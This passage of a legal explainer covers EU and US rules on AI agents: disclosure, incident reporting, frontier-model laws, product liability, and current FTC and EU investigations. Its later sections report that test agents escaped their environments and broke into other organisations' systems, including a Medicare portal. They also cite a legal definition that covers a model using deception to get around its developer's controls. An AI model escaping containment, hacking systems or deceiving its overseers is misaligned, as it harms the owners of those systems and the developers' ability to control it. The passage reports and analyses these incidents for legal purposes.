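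The Act's rules on instructions for use are fairly close to the model statement for Pigeon. From December 2027, Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems in Annex III to state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy they tested and can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give results for particular groups of people. Article 9 requires them to test the system before release against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, so choosing a pass mark after seeing the results would break this rule.

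The rules don't explicitly require disclosure of the number of trials or a list of untested uses. They also protect "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for purely personal purposes. A company that buys a high-risk agent will therefore have a right to the required information that someone using the same agent at home won't have.

One disclosure duty already applies to agents that aren't high-risk. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This should help a seller negotiating with somebody's agent. It is less clear whether a single email that an agent drafts and its user approves counts as direct interaction.

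In the United States, no general federal law requires developers of AI agents to publish test results. But Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In two of its cases, the FTC alleged that companies had made claims without adequate testing to support them.

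DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched the standard of a human lawyer. In a settlement the FTC finalised in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. The company now needs evidence to claim that its service performs like a professional.

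**Workado** advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is barely better than chance if half the texts are by AI. The company had claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts, but the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. In a 2025 order, the FTC required Workado to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims and to email its customers about the case.

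Workado's case is the more useful warning for agent developers because the product might have worked well on the kind of text it was built for, but the company advertised it for other uses. Pigeon's makers would take a similar risk if they measured one wrong address in 2,000 tasks among English-speaking office workers and then advertised that rate to hospitals in Spain.

Neither case created a duty to test. A developer can avoid the problem by making no measurable claims, and a comparison such as Sam Altman's "chief of staff" is probably too vague to prove false. "Battle-tested", which OpenAI used to describe its product for companies, is closer to a factual claim. An omission can also be deceptive if it leaves a customer with a false impression. But a developer that advertises modestly and tests little faces less risk under this law than one that publishes a number its evidence doesn't support.

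### Monitoring and reporting in the EU

Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. Article 72 of the AI Act requires a plan for actively collecting data on how a system performs throughout its life, so simply waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must include how the system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. From the postponed dates, providers will also have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

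Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. As with the Medicare breach, the reporting period starts only once somebody notices the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

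A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leaked medical letter might qualify. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Pigeon isn't one.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has these duties for the model behind dots, but a small company that builds an email agent on OpenAI's model normally doesn't. If the same company makes the model and the product, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise both, so dots would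 have one main regulator under the Act instead of 27.

For everyday failures, the General Data Protection Regulation matters more than the AI Act. A message sent to the wrong person can be a personal data breach. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people whose data leaked. These duties can protect third parties who have never used the agent. But lawyers may disagree about whether the agent's developer or its user was responsible for the data, particularly if the user approved the message.

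### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers before its law takes effect. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

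| Law | Who has the main duties | In force | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and smaller ones for some duties | 1 January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
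| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

In California, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include how often an agent pays the wrong bill. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

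California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, death or injury from stolen model weights, and death or injury from loss of control over a model. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

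Under these definitions, most of the failures in people's accounts would go unreported. Pigeon's 900 misaddressed messages caused no deaths, and its makers did not train a frontier model. Meta is large enough to have duties under the law, but reading Signal messages and giving a buyer the seller's address fall far below the threshold for harm. Even the break-in at Medicare's statistics portal probably did not qualify, unless it met the test for deception, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records and nobody reported an injury.

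The laws still have some value for people who use agents. A published framework and an independent audit may improve a company's monitoring in general, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. But compliance with these laws isn't evidence that an agent is safe to connect to a mailbox.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether people download it or use it online, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

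These facts are hard to prove when the evidence is in the developer's logs. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume facts in the claimant's favour when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. Developers therefore have a reason to keep good records of their tests, though a record of a warning they ignored could count against them.

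A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Showing that it did not know of the defect itself is not enough. The developer of an agent that loses its instructions when working through a large inbox could hardly argue that the problem was undiscoverable. The defence is more plausible for a failure that appears only when thousands of agents interact in a way no researcher had foreseen.

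The Directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Failure | Likely position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| An agent wipes a family's only copies of its photographs | Covered, as destruction of private data |
| An agent deletes an inbox that its owner also uses for work | Not covered, because the data had a professional use |
| An agent pays a false invoice | Not covered, as a purely financial loss |
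| An agent sends a medical letter to a stranger | Not covered as a breach of privacy, but covered if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |
| An agent turns off the heating and someone falls ill | Covered, as personal injury |

A victim of one of the excluded harms may still have a claim under other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules, and national law may cover lost money. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

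Under the new EU Directive, a manufacturer can't avoid liability to an injured person through terms like Meta's, which make users responsible for what Muse does. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, either. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so someone who ignored a clear request to check an address might receive less.

The Directive also lets people claim for personal injury caused by a product they never bought. If a defective component caused the harm, its supplier may be liable too, so an injured person might be able to claim from both Pigeon's makers and the developer of the model inside it. Agents on sale before 9 December remain under the old rules, and courts may have to decide when a large update counts as a new product.

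Protection in the United States varies more because most liability law is state law. Courts often enforce contract terms that require arbitration or limit what a customer can claim, though they can reject grossly unfair terms. Those terms don't normally bind someone who never agreed to them, such as the recipient of an agent's email. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but the parties later settled, so there was no final ruling on how far such claims can go.

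Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. A business that lets an agent answer its customers should therefore expect to be responsible for the answers, even if it has a separate claim against the developer.

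### Investigations and bills under way

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

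The investigation could extend the law beyond false advertising, because the FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This standard would suit harm to third parties, because they aren't shown any terms and can't switch the agent off. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Incidents during internal tests may be harder to treat as consumer injuries than failures of a product on sale.

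The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

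The case may depend on the Act's research exemption. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) mentions lawyers who argue that this exemption covers such tests. The companies could point out that they were testing models, not selling them, and that they never meant the agents to leave the laboratory. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

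On the other hand, the exemption covers only work done before a system or model goes on the market, so it gives little protection to a company testing one already on sale. The exemption also excludes real-world testing in order to protect people outside the laboratory, and the owners of the hacked systems needed that protection whether or not the escape was intentional. If the lawyers are right, a company that plans a careful trial of a high-risk system needs approval, while one that lets an agent out through a configuration error may have no duties under the Act. It would still have to obey other laws, including those against hacking.

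Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
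- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Approving a model could keep a dangerous one from the public, but it would not show whether a particular agent can safely handle a particular mailbox. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would do more for people harmed by an agent they never used, because their claims would not depend on a contract with the developer. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the draft this month.
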